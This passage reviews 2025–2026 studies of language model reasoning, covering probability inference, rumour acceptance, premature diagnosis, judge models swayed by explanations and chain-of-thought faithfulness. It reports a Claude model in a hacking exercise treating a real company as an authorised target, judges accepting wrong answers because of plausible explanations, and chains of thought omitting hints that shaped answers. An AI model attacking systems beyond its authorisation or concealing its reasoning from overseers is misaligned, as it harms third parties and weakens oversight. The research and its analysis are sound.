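Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, doubt that GPT-5's judgments reflect a consistent view of probability, because Imannezhad and colleagues used only one form of question. Their own test contains 14,320 yes-or-no questions about the word "probably". One type asks whether "probably A" and "probably B" together imply "probably A and B". They don't, just as a plaintiff's two claims can each have a probability of 0.7 while the probability that both are true is below 0.5.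 The reverse inference, from "probably A and B" to "probably A", is valid.

Many of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question. A model that always answers "yes" gets every valid inference right, which can make its average accuracy look respectable. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", and used the lower figure as the model's score. Only nine models beat chance. Rewording a negation without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points.

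They did not test GPT-5, and most of their models were open, so the result doesn't refute Imannezhad and colleagues. It does show that a test with only one form of question can hide why a model answers as it does. A habit of answering "yes" is unrelated to a story's coherence, but on such a test it could look like either a tendency to commit the conjunction fallacy or perfect resistance to it.

### Prompts as a remedy

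The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be rational. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking models to think of themselves as "a rational investor" who uses expected utility, the standard economic method of weighing each outcome by its probability. Across their twelve models, rational answers to belief questions rose by 3.3 percentage points, which was significant only at the 10% level. Asking the models to act as ordinary retail investors had no significant effect on those questions. The rational investor may be the wrong role for these problems, because expected utility is a way to make decisions using probabilities, and the conjunction and base-rate questions require judging the probabilities themselves.

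Longer instructions did no better. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce bias, and adding a summary of the mistakes people make, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The detailed description of how people choose may instead have made the model more likely to choose the same way. The researchers tested these longer prompts only on three questions about attitudes to risk, so the prompts might work differently on questions about probability.

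A warning can also make judgments worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave three older models prompts intended to reduce various biases. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first, but accuracy fell by 4.4% on a group of judgment problems that included base rates, anchoring and sunk costs. The researchers report one figure for the whole group, so the effect on the base-rate problems may have been better or worse than on the rest.

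Instructions about a specific step have worked slightly better. In Kraishan's study, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was less than a tenth of the effect and could be due to chance. Jhang's arithmetic steps nearly eliminated updating errors. Jiang and colleagues found that all the models they tested did better on conjunction problems when the prompt named the fallacy or explained how to avoid it.

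Researchers can easily write such a hint for a test because they already know which mistake the problem tends to cause. Someone who asks a model why a firm is failing, or which diagnosis fits a patient, usually doesn't know that the question contains a conjunction or that a base rate is missing. A general instruction to check for both wouldn't require the user to know this, but it would also have to work on questions where nothing is wrong, and the warnings Huang and colleagues tried suggest that models may then correct mistakes they were not making.

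## Language models that fill gaps in incomplete evidence

Unlike the Linda problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, news reports and medical notes often leave out the fact that would settle a question, so a reader has to decide whether to infer it or wait. Sometimes the task is to fill the gap, as in the test presented in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), where models replace one to three missing sentences in stories and news articles. But a model that fills gaps just as readily when asked what the evidence shows may report its own guess as a finding.

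### Noticing that a story doesn't fit

Models register when part of a story clashes with the rest. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 25 pairs of short stories, most from research on human readers. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. For example, one story describes Mary as a vegetarian before she orders a cheeseburger, while the other contains nothing that conflicts with her order.

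The researchers measured how surprising each model found the critical sentence, using a quantity called perplexity. If the model gives the sentence's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 6 means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between six equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, sentences describing a character's action had an average perplexity of 6.3 when the action fitted the story and 11.7 when it contradicted the character's established traits. All six models assigned lower probability, on average, to the contradictory sentences. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity at the end of the sentence could tell the two versions apart 80 to 96% of the time.

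The models did much worse when asked to rate the stories' coherence on a seven-point scale. Llama 3.1 70B gave the coherent versions an average of 6.5 and the incoherent ones 4.6, but Qwen2.5 7B gave both an average of 6.6. Two models that reasoned before answering did not reliably do better. One of them, Qwen3 8B, called it odd that a character named Bill exercised before and after his walks, although this doesn't contradict anything in the story.

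This comparison favours the internal measures because the researchers applied them to the right sentence, while a model giving a rating had to find the clash itself. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the internal signal may reflect surprise more than incoherence. If so, it is a poor guide to truth, since real events are often surprising.

The models seemed more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than to actions that clash with a character. Human reading times showed no such difference. The difference in perplexity is largely one of scale. Llama's perplexity rose more for setting clashes, from 16.0 to 31.3, but it roughly doubled for both kinds. However, the classifier also did better on setting clashes, so the models may rely more on general knowledge than on a story's details about a character.

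### Rumours that true posts did not establish

A false story assembled from true statements contains no contradiction to notice. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would accept such stories. They call it "narrative overfitting" when a model infers a connection between true statements and then treats the connection as if the statements had established it.

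The researchers collected 1,090 rumours from Twitter conversations about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the siege of a Sydney café. For each rumour, they gave a model a short series of posts that were individually consistent with the record but chosen to suggest that the rumour was true. Before showing it the rumour, they asked the model what had happened and how confident it was in its answer. They then showed it the rumour and asked whether the posts supported that claim. They ran this procedure five times per rumour on each of 14 models.

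Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The highest rate was 92%, for Claude 3 Haiku, and the lowest was 42%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In many cases, a model accepted a rumour after reporting high confidence in its own account. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 77% of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, and in nearly all of those cases it had rated that confidence at 0.8 or higher.

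One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The posts placed him outside the building early in the attack and later reported his death. The model produced a report with a stated confidence of 0.92, then concluded that he had died first. But the posts didn't give the order of the deaths, and the model had mistaken his early appearance in the account for evidence that he died first.

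His presence at the start is some evidence for the rumour. Suppose ten people die in an attack, four of them were there when it began, and the first to die was equally likely to be any of those four. Learning that a particular victim was there at the start raises the probability that he died first from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4. The posts make the rumour more probable, but it is still probably false. Many of the doctors and students who judged conjunctions seem to have made a similar mistake, treating support for a claim as if it made the claim likely.

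Models can also act on such inferences. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026. During an authorised hacking exercise, a Claude model inferred that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Neither fact showed that anyone had permitted an attack on the company.

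### What the acceptance rates measure

The researchers' set of rumours combined false ones with unverified ones, some of which may have been true, so these rates are not the share of false claims that the models accepted. Accepting a true rumour could still be a mistake, because the question was whether the posts supported it.

However, the word "supported" is ambiguous, much as "probable" is in the Linda problem. If it means only that the posts make the rumour about Merabet more likely, then it is correct to call the rumour supported. The models also had to answer true or false, with no option for leaving the matter open.

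The size of the gap also varied. In the Ottawa shooting example, the rumour was that the suspect had converted to Islam, and the posts mentioned reports of a conversion. Accepting that rumour requires a much smaller inference than working out who died first. A later check of 158 of the rumours found that for 6% of them, at least one post, if accurate, would have established the rumour by itself.

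The rates also don't show how often models go wrong when they read ordinary news, because the posts were selected to mislead. A reader who assumes that the posts are a fair sample may reasonably infer more from them than one who knows they were chosen to make a point. If most feeds were honest, some of the inferences these models made would usually be right. The models in the experiment could not tell from the posts alone whether their feed was honest.

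All 14 models were from 2025 or earlier, and several were small. Three generations of Claude Haiku accepted 92%, 77% and 42% of the rumours, so newer models may be considerably harder to mislead.

### Asking several copies

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to run it several times and take the majority answer. Hu and colleagues counted a rumour as accepted if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it. The acceptance rate for each model family was still between 60 and 75%.

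Voting improves accuracy only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five independent runs had a 0.7 chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would accept it with probability 0.84, so voting would make the result worse. If the five runs always agreed, the rate would stay at 0.7. The observed rates were close to those for single runs, which suggests that runs of the same model usually reached the same verdict on a given rumour. A run that repeats the same inference from the same posts adds no evidence.

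A reviewing model did little better. It had the original posts and the five reports, including their reasoning and stated confidence, but still accepted 58 to 70% of the rumours. It corrected some mistakes, rejecting the rumour about the Ottawa suspect that four of the five runs had accepted, but most of the time it repeated the unsupported step.

Polling different models should help more, provided they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows that agreement between repeated runs of one model can be a good sign that an answer is reliable, yet the majority answer can still be less accurate than one from a group of models whose errors are less alike. But different models may also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models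 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been marked. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

### Checking each claim for direct support

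Hu and colleagues tried checking the posts instead of asking for more opinions. In their system, another model labels each post by whether it would, if accurate, establish the claim by itself. If the posts strongly suggest the claim but none establishes it, the system warns the model making the judgment. For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals may suggest that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice would establish it.

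The researchers tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11 to 29 percentage points in four models. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones and generated new posts, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points.

The warning may explain only part of the improvement. Models in the warning condition could also answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour, and the experiment did not test the two changes separately. A model that never accepted any claim would score 66% (158 out of 238). With the warnings, the four models scored between 68 and 77% on the version with invented names, and each scored lower on the original. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater reluctance to accept any claim.

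The check is also more informative when it finds direct support than when it doesn't. It found a post that established the claim for 38.8% of the true claims and 6.3% of the rumours. Finding such a post therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 6 (38.8/6.3), while finding none multiplies them by about 0.65 (61.2/93.7). About a quarter of the claims without direct support were true, and warning a model about those would push it towards the wrong decision.

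Direct support is easiest to find for claims about a single fact, such as the number of people who died. The check found it for 40% of true single-fact claims and 25% of true claims that interpreted several facts, although there were only eight of the latter. Two altitude readings can together show that a plane descended rapidly, for example, but neither shows it alone. In artificial problems where several statements together proved a claim, three models correctly accepted it in at least 96% of trials. A rule that rejected every conclusion drawn from more than one post would discard correct inferences along with mistaken ones.

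### Answering medical questions with no right option

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five language models for something similar. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could decline to answer if no option was appropriate, but they still chose an option for 55 to 81% of the altered questions. Results were similar on questions from African medical schools.

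The researchers also tested the models on 861 open-ended health conversations and 191 requests that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the share of cases in which each model answered when it should instead have held back, asked a question or urged the patient to seek care.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | Same, with a safety instruction | Health conversations | Provocative requests |
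|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the provocative requests, so these tests probably don't measure a single tendency. In one of the requests, a five-year-old has clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the likely cause but still wrote the notes, so their error was following an instruction they should have refused.

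In the health conversations, the models answered too soon in 5 to 36% of the incomplete cases that could be urgent, compared with 73 to 96% of those that seemed low-risk. The low-risk figures depend on a strict standard that required a model to ask for more information before answering. When a patient described trembling hands, Grok 3 may have answered poorly, but it listed several possible causes instead of settling on one diagnosis, and it gave some interim advice before recommending a check-up.

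### Diagnosing before the evidence suffices

Some models also choose an answer too early when more evidence is coming. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each. After every observation, a model could wait for the next one or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point at which the evidence first ruled out all but the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

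Qwen3 8B, one of the nine models tested, answered before that point in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but some waited too long or never answered. In six of the seven models tested with and without reasoning, switching it on made early answers much more common. The smallest of the seven already answered early nearly every time without it. The table shows three of these seven models.

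| Model | Answered early, without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct when it answered, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 100% | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37% | 94% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 97% | 71% | 29% |

These early answers were mostly wrong, although answering early can be sensible, as when a doctor acts on a diagnosis that is 95% certain. When the researchers made the models wait until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. This isn't possible in practice, because nobody knows in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

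Reasoning did help in the protein game, where the models only had to calculate, but here a model had to decide when to stop. Reasoning about a few early symptoms may produce a convincing case for one diagnosis before the model has seen the observations that would rule it out.

The order of the evidence also mattered, as it did for the mock jurors in the Johnson trial. Feng and colleagues rearranged the observations that came before the point of sufficiency. In 29 to 53% of cases, the model then gave a different diagnosis or switched between answering and not answering. When a model reached that point in both versions, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities. The order therefore seems to have had more effect on when the models settled on a diagnosis than on the probabilities they assigned once they had enough evidence.

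Feng and colleagues reduced early answers by adding a second review. Before the system submits a diagnosis, the model must explain in a separate call which findings favour that diagnosis over the alternatives, and quote them exactly from the patient's record. Unlike the check on single posts, this review allows several findings to support a conclusion together. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points in five models, but the system also gave them a library of medical knowledge. In a test on 200 cases, removing the review lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, and removing the library lowered it by 9 to 14.5.

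Models that must request evidence can also stop requesting it too soon. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, had 32 models work through 20 blood cancer cases, requesting test results over three rounds. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when much of the genetic data needed to choose a treatment became available. Yet 91% of the written reasoning scored by the researchers met a published standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, but a well-argued diagnosis could still leave out a test result that the model had never requested.

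### A coherent story or pressure to answer

A model may fill a gap because it has high confidence in the resulting story, or because it has learned that users expect an answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes being very confident in a wrong diagnosis from giving a diagnosis despite low confidence. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" should help only with the second problem.

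The models' answers to the altered exam questions mostly reflect pressure to answer. Removing an option adds nothing to the patient's story, and exam questions normally have a correct answer, so a model may pick the closest option left. Telling the models that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess" lowered the average rate of such answers from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered questions. Grok 3 improved the most but began declining questions it could have answered.

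*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a pilot study with 30 cases, found an even larger effect. It gave two small models reference material that often covered only part of a three-part question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and say what it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. The gap-filling probably didn't come from mistaking a coherent story for a true one, since such a small change nearly eliminated it. But some answers still overstated what the material said, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5.

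Instructions seem to work less well when the evidence is misleading. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Setiawan (2026) in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. In the medical cases presented one observation at a time, misleading findings lowered accuracy by up to 27 points. Most models that reasoned also gave very high probabilities to wrong diagnoses, which pressure alone would not explain. However, the researchers measured these probabilities after the reasoning, when a model may already have written down its choice.

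The rumour experiments provide some evidence that the surrounding story matters. Three small models almost never accepted the rumours when given no posts, so a habit of saying yes doesn't explain the results. In other tests, removing the most influential post changed a model's verdict from true to false in 16% of feeds, compared with 5% for a randomly chosen post. Yet adding that post to ordinary reports of the same event did not consistently make the rumour more believable. Its effect depended on the posts around it, but those posts supplied evidence as well as a story. A better test would present the same facts both as a connected story and as a plain list, and let the models answer that the facts do not settle the question.

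Another approach is to interfere with how a model represents stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found components in small open models that were more active when the text was more like a story. Disabling one set made two models worse at choosing story endings and answering questions about stories, with no comparable loss on science questions. If these components also caused models to invent facts, disabling them should have reduced false or unsupported answers, but results on three tests of such answers were mixed.

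## Judges shown a plausible explanation for a wrong answer

Language models usually explain their answers, and developers often have a second model, called a judge model, grade the result. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. It may still be sensible for a judge to trust an explained answer more than an unexplained one, since people who know an answer can usually say why.

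### The same answers with and without explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such arguments mislead judge models. Each question was about a medical image, chart or picture, so a judge could check the answer by looking. The questions were of a kind that tends to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of them, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and this answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The first two ratings counted as a rejection.

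The judges graded the same answers again with explanations by GPT-5.4 mini. In the plain version, the model wrote 80 to 100 words justifying an answer it had been given. For a question about which country had the second-lowest income per person at the end of a chart, it wrote that Pakistan's line finished lowest and Ethiopia's just above it. In the chain-of-thought version, the explanation was the reasoning the model had produced along with its answer. In the persuasive versions, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement. The table shows averages for the 14 judges.

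| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain justifications lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points and chains of thought by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5 points, no more than an ordinary explanation did. Cai and colleagues call this effect "plausibility capture". Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the drop. Storytelling, one of the techniques, lowered rejection by about 12 points, close to the average.

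After reading a plausible explanation, judges also accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called definitely incorrect. They accepted only about 10% when the explanation was empty filler, so most of these reversals were not random variation.

The judges may have relied on the explanations because the questions were too hard for them. When they answered the questions themselves, they were right only 52% of the time. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easier questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions correctly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation and 77% when shown a persuasive one. Being able to answer a question therefore reduced the explanations' effect but did not remove it.

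### Discriminability and criterion

A judge that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more lenient toward all answers. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts the answer if the impression exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that right answers give a stronger impression on average, though some wrong answers give a stronger impression than some right ones.

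Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If W is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and R is the share of right answers it rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. The next table shows the calculation for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model.

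| | W | R | z(W) | z(R) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.406 | 0.207 | −0.238 | −0.817 | 0.58 | −0.53 |
| Plain justification | 0.177 | 0.048 | −0.927 | −1.665 | 0.74 | −1.30 |

When shown explanations, this judge caught fewer than half as many wrong answers as before. Its discriminability still rose slightly, because it also accepted most of the right answers it had previously rejected. The main change was a much lower threshold for accepting answers.

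Most of the other judges changed in the same direction. The criterion fell by 0.39 on average with plain justifications, 0.45 with chains of thought and 0.39 with persuasion, and it fell in 12 of the 14 judges. Average discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, but the uncertainty was large. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so the justifications may have made the judges slightly better or slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

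The judges had no good reason to lower their thresholds. GPT-5.4 mini had explained every answer, right or wrong, so having an explanation did not make an answer more likely to be right. The content of an explanation could still have helped, for example by pointing out part of the image that a judge had overlooked, but the small change in discriminability suggests that the judges learned little from it.

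### Why overall accuracy hid the change

At the average rates, a judge shown no explanations rejects about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepts about 64 of the 84 right ones. With plain justifications, it rejects 29 wrong answers and accepts 73 right ones. It makes 12 more mistakes on wrong answers but 9 fewer on right ones, so its accuracy falls only from 58.3% to about 56.6%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

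The effect on accuracy also depends on what share of the answers are right. Plain justifications raised the acceptance of right answers by 10.7 points and of wrong answers by 12.7. If these increases stayed the same, accuracy would rise whenever more than about 54% of the answers were right. A developer who tested a judge on a strong model's answers could conclude that explanations help, even though they led the judge to accept more of the model's wrong answers.

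Explanations also inflate the scores judges give. GPT-5.4 mini got 47% of these questions right. At the average rates, the judges would pass about two-thirds of its answers without explanations and 78% with plain justifications. If two models were equally accurate, the one that explained its answers would appear better.

### Empty and mismatched explanations

Cai and colleagues used two controls to find out which feature of the explanations changed the verdicts. The first was an empty explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without naming any. It moved the criterion slightly towards rejection, by 0.08, so extra text that looks like reasoning is not enough to cause the effect.

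The second was a chain of thought from a different question in the same subject area. It moved all 14 judges towards rejection, by 0.95 on average, and they rejected 54% of the right answers. The judges evidently responded to the explanation's content, and many treated a bad explanation as a reason to reject a right answer.

These results suggest that an explanation makes a judge more likely to accept an answer only if it supports that answer, but they don't show that the argument has to be coherent. A plausible explanation also repeats the answer, which could produce something like the illusory truth effect. A third control that restated the answer without giving reasons would help separate these causes.

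A test with pictures shows that accurate but irrelevant support can also mislead. On a separate set of questions, 12 judges rejected 73% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 57.5% of those shown with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer. The box marked the object correctly, but it appeared with both right and wrong answers, so it gave no evidence of whether an answer was right.

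### The two exceptions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini's rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, depending on the kind of explanation. Its criterion moved about 0.1 towards rejection with every plausible explanation and with the empty one, so the support an explanation gave the answer had no visible effect. Gemini also reacted least to mismatched explanations.

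Plain justifications made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising its discriminability by 0.50. Empty justifications also raised it, by 0.29, so much of the first gain must have come from something other than the information about the image in the explanations. The model was less resistant on the separate set of picture questions, where plain justifications lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. Gemini's rate on those questions barely changed.

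The amount of reasoning may explain part of Gemini's resistance. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting each company offered, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that reason at length. In a smaller test, six open models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Plausible explanations raised their average rating of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when they answered directly. But reasoning also raised the ratings of wrong answers without explanations, from 55.5 to 61.9, so it did not make these judges stricter.

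### Instructions to the judge

The researchers tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. The table gives the average results with persuasive explanations.

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Instruction to accept answers conservatively | 30.4% | 14.3% |
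| Instruction to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Warning that the explanation may bias it | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Instruction to summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The best instruction, which was to apply a stricter threshold, recovered 6 of the 16 percentage points lost when judges saw the explanations. This fits the finding that the threshold had moved. The instruction's effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3-12B raised its rejection rate for wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, while InternVL3.5-8B became slightly less likely to reject them. The warnings had almost no effect on average.

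Judges caught more wrong answers when the explanation was hidden than with any of the instructions, but they also rejected about twice as many right ones. Hiding the explanation is only an option when the answer alone matters, since a judge can't grade a student's proof or a model's medical reasoning without reading it.

### Human readers

Derek Koehler's review showed that people become more confident in an outcome after explaining it themselves, and a model's explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations from language models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They overestimated it when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers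 more accurately when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that an uncertain answer sounded uncertain.

Two later experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on difficult yes-or-no questions, showing them answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested 125 high-school graduates on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half were wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four additions: R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards,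 or arguments for and against the answer.

| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| | Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| | Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| | Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| | Argument written afterwards | 58.0% | 74.0% |
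| | Chain of thought | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| | Summary of chain of thought | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

In both experiments, a one-sided argument made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. It had the same effect on most of the judge models. But people's acceptance rose more for right answers, so the explanations did not simply mislead them. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation. That left less room for acceptance of wrong answers to rise.

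In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%. Sources were the only addition that made people accept fewer wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. People did best on wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of 4 to 7 points could easily be due to chance.

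A raw chain of thought may be more useful than a polished argument because it can show a model struggling. Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose chains of thought they found helpful and 36% of the others. The published figures imply that about 55% of the first group and 44% of the second were right. People therefore had some reason to distrust a confusing chain, but they reacted far more strongly than the evidence justified. When the arguments were written after the answers, 51% of the answers with helpful arguments were right, compared with 47% of the others. A model told to defend an answer can do so about equally well whether or not the answer is right.

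In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

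*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a small result in favour of explanations. When 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, a model's explanations increased their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These overall figures could mean that the volunteers judged each answer better, or that they agreed more often with a model that was usually right.

### Contradictions and omissions

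People do notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The two kinds of explanation accompanied different questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

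Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled this better by adding flaws to sound chains of thought. Each of 800 participants read one chain about whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable, and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the correct reports must have been lucky guesses. These rates give a discriminability of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for missing steps.

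A missing step can leave a chain of thought reading smoothly, while a contradiction makes it less coherent. This fits Kahneman's idea that "what you see is all there is". Language models given the same task were also much worse at catching omissions than the other flaws, and omissions were the most common flaw in the models' own unedited chains of thought. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

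### What a chain of thought shows about how a model reached its answer

Readers may also take a coherent chain of thought as a record of how a model reached its answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered. Participants still rated these arguments as the most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, finding 83% of them helpful, compared with 56.5% of the chains of thought.

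Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by prompting models with solved multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models often chose A on the next question and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reasoning models also often used hints without mentioning them.

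*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common form of this test. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The same paper argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the steps it describes may have contributed to the answer even if the hint did too. A chain can also mention a hint that played no part in the reasoning, so searching the text for the hint can mislead in both directions. These objections make it harder to estimate how often chains are unfaithful, but a chain that omits a decisive hint is still an incomplete account of why the model answered as it did.

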